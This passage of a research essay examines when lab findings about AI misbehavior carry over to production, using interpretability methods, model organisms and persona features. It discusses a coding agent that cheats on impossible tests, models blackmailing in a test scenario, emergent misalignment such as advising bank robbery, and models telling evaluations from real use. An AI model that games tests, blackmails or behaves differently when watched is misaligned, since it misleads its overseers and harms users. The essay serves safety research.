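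So the redundancy objection holds in some cases. If a behavior is common, easy to recognize and easy to replay, a developer should study it in production and has little need to extrapolate. Researchers may still have used the lab result to choose which pattern to ablate, but then it plays what Pérez-González and Iranzo call a heuristic role, which means it helps researchers design a test but isn't evidence for the result. The lab result matters as evidence when replays don't settle the question, as with rare failures and new uses.

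### Having the parts and using them

Two systems with the same weights have the same features and circuits. The TGN1412 disaster probably happened because humans and monkeys differ in their parts, and two uses of one network can't differ in that way. The "desperate" direction exists in the coding agent even while the agent is formatting a table, though the direction may be inactive then.

The parts of the network that operate can differ between the lab and production. A soldier home on leave has the same body he had on the controlled diet, but exercise now makes him eat more. Similarly, the "desperate" pattern could stay inactive in production, or become active alongside something else that cancels its effect.

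This is still a real advantage over animal research, and an equation from Khosrowi helps to explain it. Let X be the cause, Y the effect and W a background condition that changes how strongly X acts:

Y = *c* + *b*X + *g*WX + *v*

Here *c* is a constant and *v* stands for all other influences. Raising X by one unit changes Y by *b* + *g*W. Two populations can differ in W, which is often easy to measure, but they can also differ in *g*. Khosrowi's example is extra tutoring, which might make schooling more effective in one population and less effective in another, where classmates look down on pupils who need tutoring. A researcher who has learned *g* in the first population still has to find out whether *g* is the same in the second.

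A network with a single set of weights responds to a given input in the same way in the lab and in production, so if W includes everything relevant in the input, *b* and *g* must be the same in both. Suppose that impossible tests raise the rate of cheating by 40 percentage points when W = 0, and by only 5 when the agent has an instruction to report contradictory tests (W = 1). Then *b* is 40 and *g* is −35. A researcher could learn both in the lab, and would then only need to check whether customers' agents have the instruction.

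"Everything relevant in the input" is hard to identify, because a production agent may have read thousands of lines of code and tool output, and any of it could be a condition that nobody varied in the lab. Models clearly do register some differences between the lab and production. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage.

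Developers also add standing instructions and safety filters to the model customers use, and they revise these after release. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate of misbehavior varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. Such revisions may be part of the reason.

### Four gaps between lab and production

The weights stay the same only across the narrowest gap that an extrapolation might have to cross. The table lists four such gaps, using the coding agent as the example.

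| Gap | Example | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new inputs | From constructed coding tasks to customers' projects | All the parts are present, and identical input produces the same response | Whether real inputs activate the same parts, and what else they activate |
| A further-trained version | From the agent in the lab study to its next update | The new weights started out as the old ones | Whether training weakened the circuit, removed it or gave it a different effect |
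| A different model | From Claude to another developer's agent | The two probably learned from similar text by similar methods | Whether the other model has a counterpart of the circuit at all |
| A future model or use | To next year's agent, or to a tool that nobody has connected yet | How earlier models and uses turned out | The inputs, and for a future model the weights as well |

Anyone who has the weights can narrow the second and third gaps by inspecting both networks, since both exist. For the last gap, there may be nothing to inspect. The gaps often occur together, because by the time a lab study comes out, customers may be using a newer version of the model on tasks the researchers never tried.

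### Common ancestry as a reason to presume sameness

When biologists cannot compare mechanisms in two species directly, they sometimes presume that the mechanisms are similar because the species share an ancestor. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* breaks this reasoning into two steps. Researchers first find a trait in many related species and infer that their common ancestor had it. They then establish that the target species descends from the same ancestor and infer that it probably has the trait too. Evolution modifies what is already there, piece by piece, and every version has to be viable, which limits how different the descendants can become.

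This reasoning can work even between distantly related species. Yeast has two counterparts of the human gene for the enzyme that statins block, although the pathway that uses this enzyme makes ergosterol in yeast instead of cholesterol. Yeast can't have high blood cholesterol, but researchers used it to study how statins affect other processes in the cell. They found that yeast cells compensate for statins by increasing the activity of many genes, and experiments on human cells gave consistent results.

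Common descent is much better evidence that two species share the parts of a mechanism than that the whole organisms will respond alike, because another mechanism may mask the effect of the shared one. People and monkeys did share the mechanism by which TGN1412 acts in monkeys.

Further training adjusts a model's existing weights in many small steps, so a circuit in the old version has probably left a recognizable descendant in the new one. But the descendant may not have the same effect, and developers often train a model further to change its behavior. If they trained the coding agent to report contradictory tests, the "desperate" pattern might survive but no longer lead to cheating.

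OpenAI's forecasts give a rough idea of how much behavior persists from one version to the next. A naive forecast assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. OpenAI's simulation was closer than the naive forecast for only 11 of the 20 categories, and in nine categories the rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between the two versions. But calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so nobody could have predicted it from the behavior of earlier versions.

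Models that different developers trained from scratch have no common ancestor of this kind. They started from different sets of random numbers, so any resemblance has to come from similar designs, training text and methods. These may well produce similar circuits, but the argument from descent doesn't apply.

For separate models, it makes more sense to ask whether a result holds across dissimilar systems. Wilde and Parkkinen illustrate this robustness reasoning with benzo[a]pyrene, which caused tumors in eight species, including newts and ducks. The species have to be related closely enough that humans plausibly have the same mechanism, but different enough that their results are unlikely to be misleading in the same way.

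Office blackmail does poorly by this standard, since the rates varied so widely among the 22 models. Even unanimous results would have been weak evidence about production, because all 22 models read emails from the same scenario, and something odd about it could have misled them all. Testing more models helps researchers generalize from one model to another, but they have to vary the scenario to narrow the gap between lab and production.

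Sheahan and Carroll compared two dissimilar tests. They ranked models by how often a grader objected to their replies in ordinary WildChat conversations, then compared that ranking with the same models' existing scores on Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to bring out serious misbehavior. The rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. But Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as hallucination, in which case the agreement is weak evidence that Petri predicts serious misbehavior in real use. Robust results like this one suggest that two tests measure something in common, but researchers still have to find out what it is.

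### Explaining and forecasting

The amount of evidence available from production also depends on whether the behavior has happened there yet. Khosrowi calls an extrapolation *attributive* if both the suspected cause and the effect have already been observed in the target, and the question is whether one produced the other. The aflatoxin case was attributive, with hepatitis B as the rival explanation. An extrapolation is *predictive* if neither has occurred in the target yet, as when an agency plans to hand out bed nets where nobody has had them.

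The coding agent is an attributive case, because agents in production do meet impossible tests and cheat, and there are transcripts to replay. Office blackmail is a predictive case, because as far as anyone knows, no production transcript contains it.

In some intermediate cases, the cause has already occurred in production but a new agent's response to it has not. For example, customers have given a developer's old agent impossible tests, but the developer has not yet released the new one. OpenAI designed its simulations for this situation.

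### What breaking the circle would mean

Breaking the circle means finding evidence about the target that is inconclusive alone but raises confidence in the causal claim when combined with the result from the source. *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson, 2019) gives essentially this reply to Howick and colleagues, who had also raised the redundancy objection.

Williamson's examples include DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible. By 1982 researchers had established that it causes cancer in animals. In 2000 the IARC lowered its rating of the danger to humans, because DEHP seemed to cause liver tumors in rats and mice through a process not relevant to people. By 2011 there was evidence of other pathways, some of them relevant to people, and the IARC raised the rating again. The animal cancers were undisputed both times, but the IARC changed its view of how much they showed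 about humans.

Weinberger (2015), in *Causal Inference Across Populations*, gives a simpler example. Suppose a jobs program keeps former prisoners from reoffending entirely by giving them income. Someone who wants to repeat the program elsewhere can look up what jobs pay there. Finding similar pay doesn't show that the program will work, but it is a reason to be more confident. Weinberger admits that it doesn't establish how confident to be, but still considers it progress.

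An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. The claim is that impossible tests cause cheating in production. The mechanism is "shared" if impossible tests set off the same internal process there as in the lab. The marker is a rise in the "desperate" pattern in production transcripts with impossible tests. Suppose a researcher starts with these estimates:

- The probability that the mechanism is shared is 0.3.
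- The causal claim has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.05 if it is not.
- The marker has a probability of 0.9 if the mechanism is shared and 0.2 if it is not.

Before she looks for the marker, her confidence in the causal claim is

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.305

If she finds the marker, Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that the mechanism is shared:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

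Her confidence in the causal claim is now

0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.05 ≈ 0.61

(This assumes that the marker bears on the claim only by showing whether the mechanism is shared.)

If nobody had done the lab study, she could still discover that impossible tests raise the "desperate" pattern in production, but she would have little reason to connect the pattern with cheating. Suppose the 0.9 for the causal claim falls to 0.1 and everything else stays the same.

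| Confidence that impossible tests cause cheating in production | Before finding the marker | After finding it |
|---|---|---|
| With the lab study | 0.305 | 0.610 |
| Without the lab study | 0.065 | 0.083 |

Her probability is about 0.31 with the lab study alone and about 0.08 with the marker alone, but above one half with both.

The initial probability that the lab and production agents share the mechanism depends on their ancestry. If they have the same weights, she might set it at 0.7, and the marker would then raise her confidence from about 0.65 to 0.83. Even a perfect marker could not raise her confidence above 0.9, which is the most the lab study supports when the mechanism is certainly shared.

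The result also depends on how much likelier the marker is when the mechanism is shared than when it is not. If its probability is 0.9 either way, the calculation becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.3

and her confidence in the causal claim stays at 0.305. The "desperate" pattern would be useless in just this way if it rose during every long and difficult task, whether or not an honest program could pass the tests.

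## When a feature or circuit counts as the same in two settings

A rise in the "desperate" pattern in production supports the extrapolation only if the pattern is the same one that led to cheating in the lab. "The same" can mean four things, which the table lists from the weakest claim to the strongest.

| What is the same | How to test it with the coding agent | What might still differ |
|---|---|---|
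| The label | Check that the description "desperate" predicts when each feature is active on new text | The features themselves |
| The direction | Find the direction in lab recordings, then measure it in production transcripts | Whether the agent's behavior depends on it |
| The effect of intervening | Ablate the direction in lab runs and in replayed production runs, and see whether cheating falls in both | What activates it, and the steps from there to cheating |
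| The causes and effects | Replace the impossible test and see whether the pattern falls in both, then trace which later components respond to it | Other routes to cheating that bypass it |

### From a label to a mechanism

Labels are weak evidence that two features are the same, because they depend on who writes them. Often the label is a description that a language model writes after reading passages on which the feature is active. Researchers then score the description by how well it picks out further passages. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives examples of two different features in one autoencoder whose descriptions both begin with "punctuation marks". Both descriptions scored badly, but a good score would not have made them strong evidence either. Descriptions can score well even on random structure, according to *Position: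 Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026).

If the lab and production agents have the same weights, researchers can take the direction *v* they found in the lab and compute *h*·*v* throughout a production transcript, without having to compare labels. To avoid mistaking general difficulty for desperation, they should compare transcripts with impossible tests to transcripts with hard but passable ones.

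Even a clear difference would not show that the pattern does anything. Joshi and colleagues use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which sorts causal questions into three rungs. For the coding agent they would be:

- **Association:** Is the pattern stronger in runs where the agent cheats?
- **Intervention:** Does changing the pattern change how often the agent cheats?
- **Counterfactual:** In this particular run, would the agent have been honest without the pattern?

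Evidence for a weaker claim does not justify a stronger one. For example, the pattern might be stronger in cheating runs only because something earlier in the network causes both the pattern and the cheating. Anthropic's steering experiments intervened on the pattern, so they support the claim that strengthening it raised cheating on the tasks tested. They don't establish that the pattern is *the* mechanism of cheating, or that it works the same way on other tasks.

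Ablation gives better evidence than steering that a feature or circuit is the same in two settings. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) mentions a dispute about interventions that may activate dormant pathways, which are routes through a network that the network was not using. Steering can do this because it adds α*v* to the activation *h* whether or not the direction *v* was already active. Ablation subtracts (*h*·*v*)*v*, which is zero when *h*·*v* is zero. So if ablating a direction reduces cheating in production, the direction was probably active there and contributing, whereas steering can increase cheating through a direction that production runs never activate.

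A researcher could compare the pattern's downstream effects by recording its level in a lab run with impossible tests, then setting it to that level in a production run with tests that can be passed. If the pattern leads to cheating through the same steps in both settings, cheating should rise about as much in production as it does in the lab.

### An intervention that worked for the wrong reason

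All these experiments need a comparison that shows what an arbitrary change to the network would have done. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how misleading the obvious comparison can be. The experiment concerned two computations in the same model. The model first answered a multiple-choice question that came with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, then explained its answer in a separate turn. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the explanation drew on the information that had produced the answer or the model made up a plausible story afterwards.

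The sentence about the expert raised the rate of choosing the named option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models. In three of the four models tested, no more than 1.8% of explanations gave the expert as the reason. We can't tell from the omission alone whether the expert's choice influenced the explanation, since a model could use the information without mentioning it.

In one model, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that very accurately predicted which option the expert had named (*R*² = 0.95). Intervening on it affected the explanation more than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels for the expert's option and fitted a direction to them by the same procedure. This meaningless direction reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

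The same check would be easy to run on the coding agent. Suppose steering with the "desperate" direction raises cheating by 20 percentage points. The researchers shuffle the labels on the recordings they used to find the direction, fit a new one, and steer with that. If cheating rises by 14 points, only the remaining 6 are evidence about desperation. They should also check that both interventions changed the model's activity by similar amounts, because two directions of length one can still produce edits of different sizes. A fourth model passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one measure, but the edits were unequal, so that result is hard to interpret.

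### How much sameness the argument needs

Steel's method requires less than a full match between the lab and production. With the "desperate" pattern as the bottleneck, a researcher only has to show that the same direction is active in production and that impossible tests activate it there. The evidence for the last link, from the pattern to cheating, comes from the lab.

If a researcher ablates the pattern in production and cheating falls, she has directly tested the link between them that she took from the lab study, and no longer needs the lab for it. If she also shows that all the causes and effects match, she has learned the whole mechanism in production and the lab study is redundant, which is the problem in the extrapolator's circle. If the patterns in the two settings share only a label, she can't even be sure she is measuring the right thing. The lab study is most useful when she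 can measure the pattern and what activates it in production but can't test its effect there, or can test it in only some cases.

Probably the most realistic case is that researchers can replay only some of the relevant production transcripts. Suppose a thousand production transcripts contain impossible tests, but only fifty come from projects that researchers can replay well. If ablating the pattern reduces cheating in those fifty, that is some reason to think the pattern has the same effect in the other 950. This is still an extrapolation, because projects that are easy to replay may be smaller and simpler, but the gap is narrower than the one between the lab and production.

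Having the same weights also helps to justify the borrowed link, since the weights include the connections from the pattern to later layers. A model that another developer trained from scratch doesn't share a coordinate system with the lab agent, so researchers have to find the counterpart of *v* in that model before they can measure it.

### Features depend on the search

Finding a feature's counterpart can be hard even within a single network. Paulo and Belrose trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. The autoencoders differed only in the random seed, which sets their initial weights. If the network had one true set of features and the method reliably found it, both autoencoders should have learned the same 32,768 features.

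The features were paired to maximize their average similarity. An autoencoder has one direction for detecting each feature and another for writing it back into the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if pairing by either direction gave it the same partner and each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the partner's corresponding direction (1 means identical, 0 means perpendicular). Only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

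An unshared feature can still have a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest available partner seemed to respond to characters embedded in longer words. Even after Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. They conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

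The instability depends partly on the method. Autoencoders with an older design and a different penalty for activating many features agreed more, and earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% agreement using smaller autoencoders. Longer training increased agreement, but adding features reduced it, which gives some reason to doubt that a large enough autoencoder will find every feature.

Suppose one team trains an autoencoder on lab recordings of the coding agent and another trains one on production recordings. The first team finds a "desperate" feature and the second doesn't. The teams could conclude little from this, because a second autoencoder trained on the lab recordings with a different random seed might also have missed the feature. They should train one autoencoder and use it on both sets of recordings. This makes the measurements comparable, though it doesn't show that the feature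 is a natural unit of the network.

### Are neurons a better unit?

Another way to avoid the problem is to use individual neurons, the units that make up the network. Finding them requires no extra training, and in two copies of a model with the same weights, each neuron has an exact counterpart. Researchers turned to autoencoders largely because neurons seemed uninterpretable, with a single neuron responding to several unrelated things.

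In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that view in an essay arguing that most neurons are understandable. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and each direction counts as a pole. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

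Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an early image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long cited it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. Cammarata says it detects pointed, V-shaped contours and also responds to foxes and V-shaped flames. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL in 2023, but now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500.

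In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used neurons to trace circuits. Anthropic researchers found in November that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

People disagree about how much this changes. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable. "Pointed things" is a fair description of cats and cars, but a researcher who defines "main job" loosely enough could find one for almost any neuron.

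If Cammarata is broadly right, the choice of seed should matter much less for comparisons between copies of the same model. But a neuron with one main function may still have different effects in different settings. Nanda worries that even if we understand what a neuron responds to, it may play an unexpected role in combination with others. A neuron that detects failing tests might lead the agent to report the problem in one project and to special-case the tests in another.

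### Many circuits for one behavior

Readable neurons don't make circuits unique either. Méloux and colleagues showed this in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. They trained one to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by separately detecting "first without second" and "second without first". Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ.

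Their example network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They removed every possible combination of parts, within the limits of their definition of a circuit, and tested whether the remainder still computed XOR. In 85 cases it did, perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked backwards from two candidate algorithms, looking for places in the network where interventions had exactly the effects that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms fit perfectly, in a combined 159 ways.

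When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had just one interpretation, and choosing the simplest didn't narrow them down to one.

Language models are very different from these toys, and one result suggests that the problem might be less severe for them. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model has to do a great many things with its neurons. On the other hand, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale has to explain why. (This is an extrapolation problem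 too.)

For the coding agent, non-uniqueness can mislead in two ways. One team might find a circuit for cheating in lab transcripts and another team a different one in production, even though the network does the same thing in both. Or a circuit might reproduce the agent's cheating perfectly in the lab but fail in production, because it was only one of many that fit the lab data. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that proved brittle in this way when the inputs changed.

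Researchers can reduce both problems by choosing a circuit, or a small set of candidates, before they look at production data, and predicting what ablating each one will do in production. Circuits that give the same results on every lab task may give different results on customers' projects, so production data can rule some of them out. This is a better use of production transcripts than searching them for a new circuit and judging whether it resembles the one found in the lab.

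Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation need not be unique, as long as it lets us predict and control the behavior. But an explanation may do this in the lab and not in production. Joshi and colleagues similarly reply to pragmatists that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the one we care about. A developer who only wants to reduce cheating on lab tasks can ignore the other 84 circuits, but one who wants to forecast cheating in production has to worry about any that imply different behavior there.

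The way researchers write about circuits makes this easy to overlook. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the level of evidence behind each. In 53.5% of them, the wording could suggest a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Typically, researchers showed that an intervention had an effect and then wrote of "the circuit", or trained a probe and concluded that the model "encodes" something. The rate was highest for papers on circuit discovery.

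These figures describe wording and don't show that the findings are wrong. Language models did the coding and ignored hedges such as "may encode", and a stricter reading of conventional phrases reduced the rate to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the survey as evidence that interpretability findings are untrustworthy. A reader judging whether a lab result could apply to production should still check whether the experiment supports the paper's wording.

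### Same behavior, different internals?

Rats and pigs both get rid of phenol but rely on different reactions, and AI models might similarly share a behavior without sharing a mechanism. Researchers can study this using *model organisms*, which are AI models they deliberately train to show some unusual behavior, usually by *fine-tuning* (training an existing model further on selected data). They can produce the same behavior by several methods and then look for differences inside the resulting models.

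Some organisms proved surprisingly easy to read. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 organisms built from seven models. Some had been fine-tuned to believe false facts, others to give dangerous advice or hide a secret word, and one to prefer cats. The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference in activity over the first five tokens (words or pieces of words). Although the text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, the difference often revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". Adding the difference to the activity of the cat-loving model made the model mention cats in a joke about a barista and a physicist.

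An AI agent used these readings to try to work out what each organism had learned. It did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting. Every example in the fine-tuning data is about the same subject, so the model learns to keep that subject active all the time. When the researchers removed the trace, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly eliminated the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended behavior less well.

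A researcher studying cheating in a model organism could mistake a side effect of its training for the mechanism of cheating. If the organism was trained on thousands of transcripts about tampering with tests, a "tests" signal might be active even while it writes a poem. A production agent that learned to cheat during broad training might have no such signal.

### The model organism lottery

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tests how much the training method matters when the behavior is held constant, using 61 model organisms built from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each organism has one of three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

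They used seven training methods. They trained some organisms to imitate example conversations, some on invented documents about the quirk, and others on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Each of these three methods had a version with unrelated data and a version without, which makes six. The seventh method, which they considered more realistic, was to work the quirk into the data for one of OLMo's original training stages. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, mostly within 6 percentage points of the rate for the organism trained by the seventh method.

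Four interpretability tools then gave very different results for organisms that behaved alike. One tool was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Organisms made with the more realistic method were usually among the hardest for the oracle to read. The ranking of the other methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model.

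The largest drop came from distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Szablewski and colleagues used trained organisms as teachers for models of the other family. The students showed their teachers' quirks, but the oracle identified them only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the organisms trained directly. For students whose teacher had learned from preferred and rejected replies, the rate was 5.6%.

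They also failed to confirm the remedy that Minder and colleagues had proposed, which was to mix in unrelated data. In eight comparisons using the oracle, mixing made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The order of the training examples also made little difference, so the gaps between methods are probably not just noise, but they checked the effect of order only for the baking quirk.

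Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that organisms with matched behavior can also differ in how much damage the training did. Two of the baking organisms each expressed the quirk about 71% of the time, but one answered ordinary questions normally while the other fell into repeating itself.

Organisms with more of this damage also tended to be harder to read. Wang and colleagues tested 19 of them with the *logit lens*, a tool that translates activity partway through a network into the words it points toward. The tool recovered the quirk better from organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and more of their ability to chat (0.61). The team found a similar relationship in 80 other organisms, which had hidden rules for decisions such as whether to buy a car. When they retrained these organisms with preferred and rejected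 replies, those whose general abilities recovered most also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens.

This need not contradict Szablewski and colleagues, who found that more realistic training usually made quirks *harder* to read. A model can acquire a behavior realistically without being closer to the original in its general abilities, and the two findings rest mainly on different tools. They also found that, for the Italian food quirk, the more realistic organism was not among the hardest to read with the logit lens.

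### Why unequal readability is not proof

The tools mostly measured something other than the mechanisms that produce the behavior in these organisms. The oracle's input, for example, was activity on prompts that did not trigger the quirk. The results therefore don't establish that the organisms produce the same behavior by different mechanisms, though that may well be true of some of them, since different training could easily leave different circuits behind.

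A simplified equation shows why this matters. Let *x* be a piece of text, and suppose that fine-tuning changes the network's activity by

*h*ₜᵣₐᵢₙₑ𝒹(*x*) − *h*ₒᵣᵢ𝓰ᵢₙₐₗ(*x*) = *t* + *m*(*x*)

Here *t* is a constant trace present on all text, and *m*(*x*) is a change that appears only when the text triggers the quirk. On text that has nothing to do with submarines or cakes, *m*(*x*) is close to zero, so a tool detects mainly *t*. Two organisms could have the same *m*(*x*), and so the same mechanism for the quirk, but such different traces that one would be easy to read and the other hard.

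Szablewski and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind for their distilled models. The original organisms learned from stylistically odd data, which may have left a trace, while the students learned from their teachers' more ordinary outputs. General damage to a network could also make a tool work badly without changing the quirk's mechanism. The explanation based on the trace is too simple, though, because removing the trace made Minder and colleagues' models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, so it must have helped with those predictions.

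Researchers would have to intervene while the quirk is happening to show that two organisms have different mechanisms. They could find a direction whose ablation stops one organism from mentioning submarines, then ablate it in another organism built from the same original model. If the second organism keeps mentioning submarines, and the direction passes the scrambled-label test in the first, the two probably work differently. Equal readability wouldn't prove that they work the same way, either.

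The coding agent in production may be one of the harder cases. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to detect the earlier in training a model acquires them, and an agent that cheats because its training rewarded passing tests may have learned to do so over a long and varied process. Researchers could build a model organism that cheats as often as the production agent, develop a probe that detects its cheating every time, and still miss the cheating in production.

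## Evidence that misbehavior in the lab and in production shares features

Researchers have good evidence that different lab models can misbehave through the same feature. They have much less evidence about real use. The closest studies look at coding sessions by a developer's staff. The table lists four comparisons, starting with the one furthest from production.

| Source | Target | Shared feature | Test by intervention |
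|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on one kind of bad advice | GPT-4o fine-tuned on another kind | "Toxic persona" | Steering caused misalignment and suppressed it |
| A model that gives wrong health advice | A model that wrongly validates users' beliefs | "Provocative" | Steering raised both behaviors |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad advice | GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests | "Toxic persona", at a lower level | Steering raised two of three related misbehaviors |
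| Stories and role-play | Real coding sessions with Claude | Directions for emotions and personalities | Steering changed the rate of destructive actions |

### One persona behind many kinds of bad advice

*Emergent misalignment* occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same result with bad advice. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on 6,000 wrong answers about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

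To find out what these copies had in common, the researchers ran one sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. From its 2.1 million features they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, and steered the model with each one. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned.

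The rise in this feature also separated every misaligned copy from every aligned one. This result is a little less impressive because the researchers had ranked the features by their average rise across nine of the misaligned copies. But they report that a single misaligned copy is enough to identify the most relevant features, so the result probably doesn't depend much on how they ranked them.

Soligo and colleagues did an experiment closer to the kind needed for extrapolation. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team computed the average difference in activity between one misaligned model organism's misaligned and aligned answers. Ablating this direction made many other misaligned models more aligned. A researcher would like to find a direction in the lab and then show that ablating it also reduces misbehavior in production.

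OpenAI's copies all descend from GPT-4o, so they would likely share a feature if fine-tuning strengthened something already in that model. Wang and colleagues think that models learn various personas from ordinary text and that training on bad advice strengthens the nasty ones. As evidence, they found that rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also caused broad misalignment. A reward carries far less information than thousands of written examples, which suggests that the model had already learned most of what it needed to behave this way.

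*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. It extracts the persona directions before any misaligned organism exists, and compares interventions on them with interventions on random directions. This matters because a feature found only by looking at a misaligned model might describe the misbehavior without causing it.

Models with no common ancestor seem to have similar features too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) studied four open-weight models. Fine-tuning them on misaligned data strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, which are characters users ask a model to play to get around its restrictions. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When the researchers searched a million web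 documents for text linked to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. If most models learn from such stories, that would explain why their features resemble each other. However, the resemblance is only between the features' descriptions, which is the weakest of the four kinds of sameness.

### What the persona feature leaves out

No single feature, including the toxic persona, reproduced any misaligned model's full pattern of misbehavior. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. Steering with the toxic persona increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors.

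Some of the relevant features become *less* active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes several features that help keep the model's behavior aligned and that became less active after training on bad advice. Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training suppressed features related to safety and to being an assistant. A researcher who searched production transcripts only for features that become more active would miss an agent that misbehaves because a restraining feature is less active.

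It is also unclear how often ordinary training would produce emergent misalignment. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written data, including insecure functions from real codebases, misalignment stayed below 1% unless the model also became noticeably incoherent. Wang and colleagues note that their case was easy in other ways because they already knew what the misbehavior was, could reproduce it at will, and compared models separated by only a brief period of training.

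### Comparing good and bad responses from one model

OpenAI's first method required two versions of a model, one with the misbehavior and one without. A developer investigating a production agent may not have a suitable pair, or the two versions may differ in thousands of ways. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead uses a single model and a prompt to which it sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and estimates which features pushed the model toward the bad response.

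They could do this by resetting each feature to its average level and measuring how much less likely the bad response became, but with about 2 million features it would take too long. They use an approximation instead. Let *L* be the negative logarithm of the response's probability, so that a higher *L* means a less likely response. Let *a* be the network's activity at some point in the prompt, *ā* its average activity over many prompts, and *d* the feature's direction. The gradient *g* gives the rate at which *L* changes with the activity. Resetting the feature to its average changes *L* by roughly

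δ = −(*g*·*d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*)

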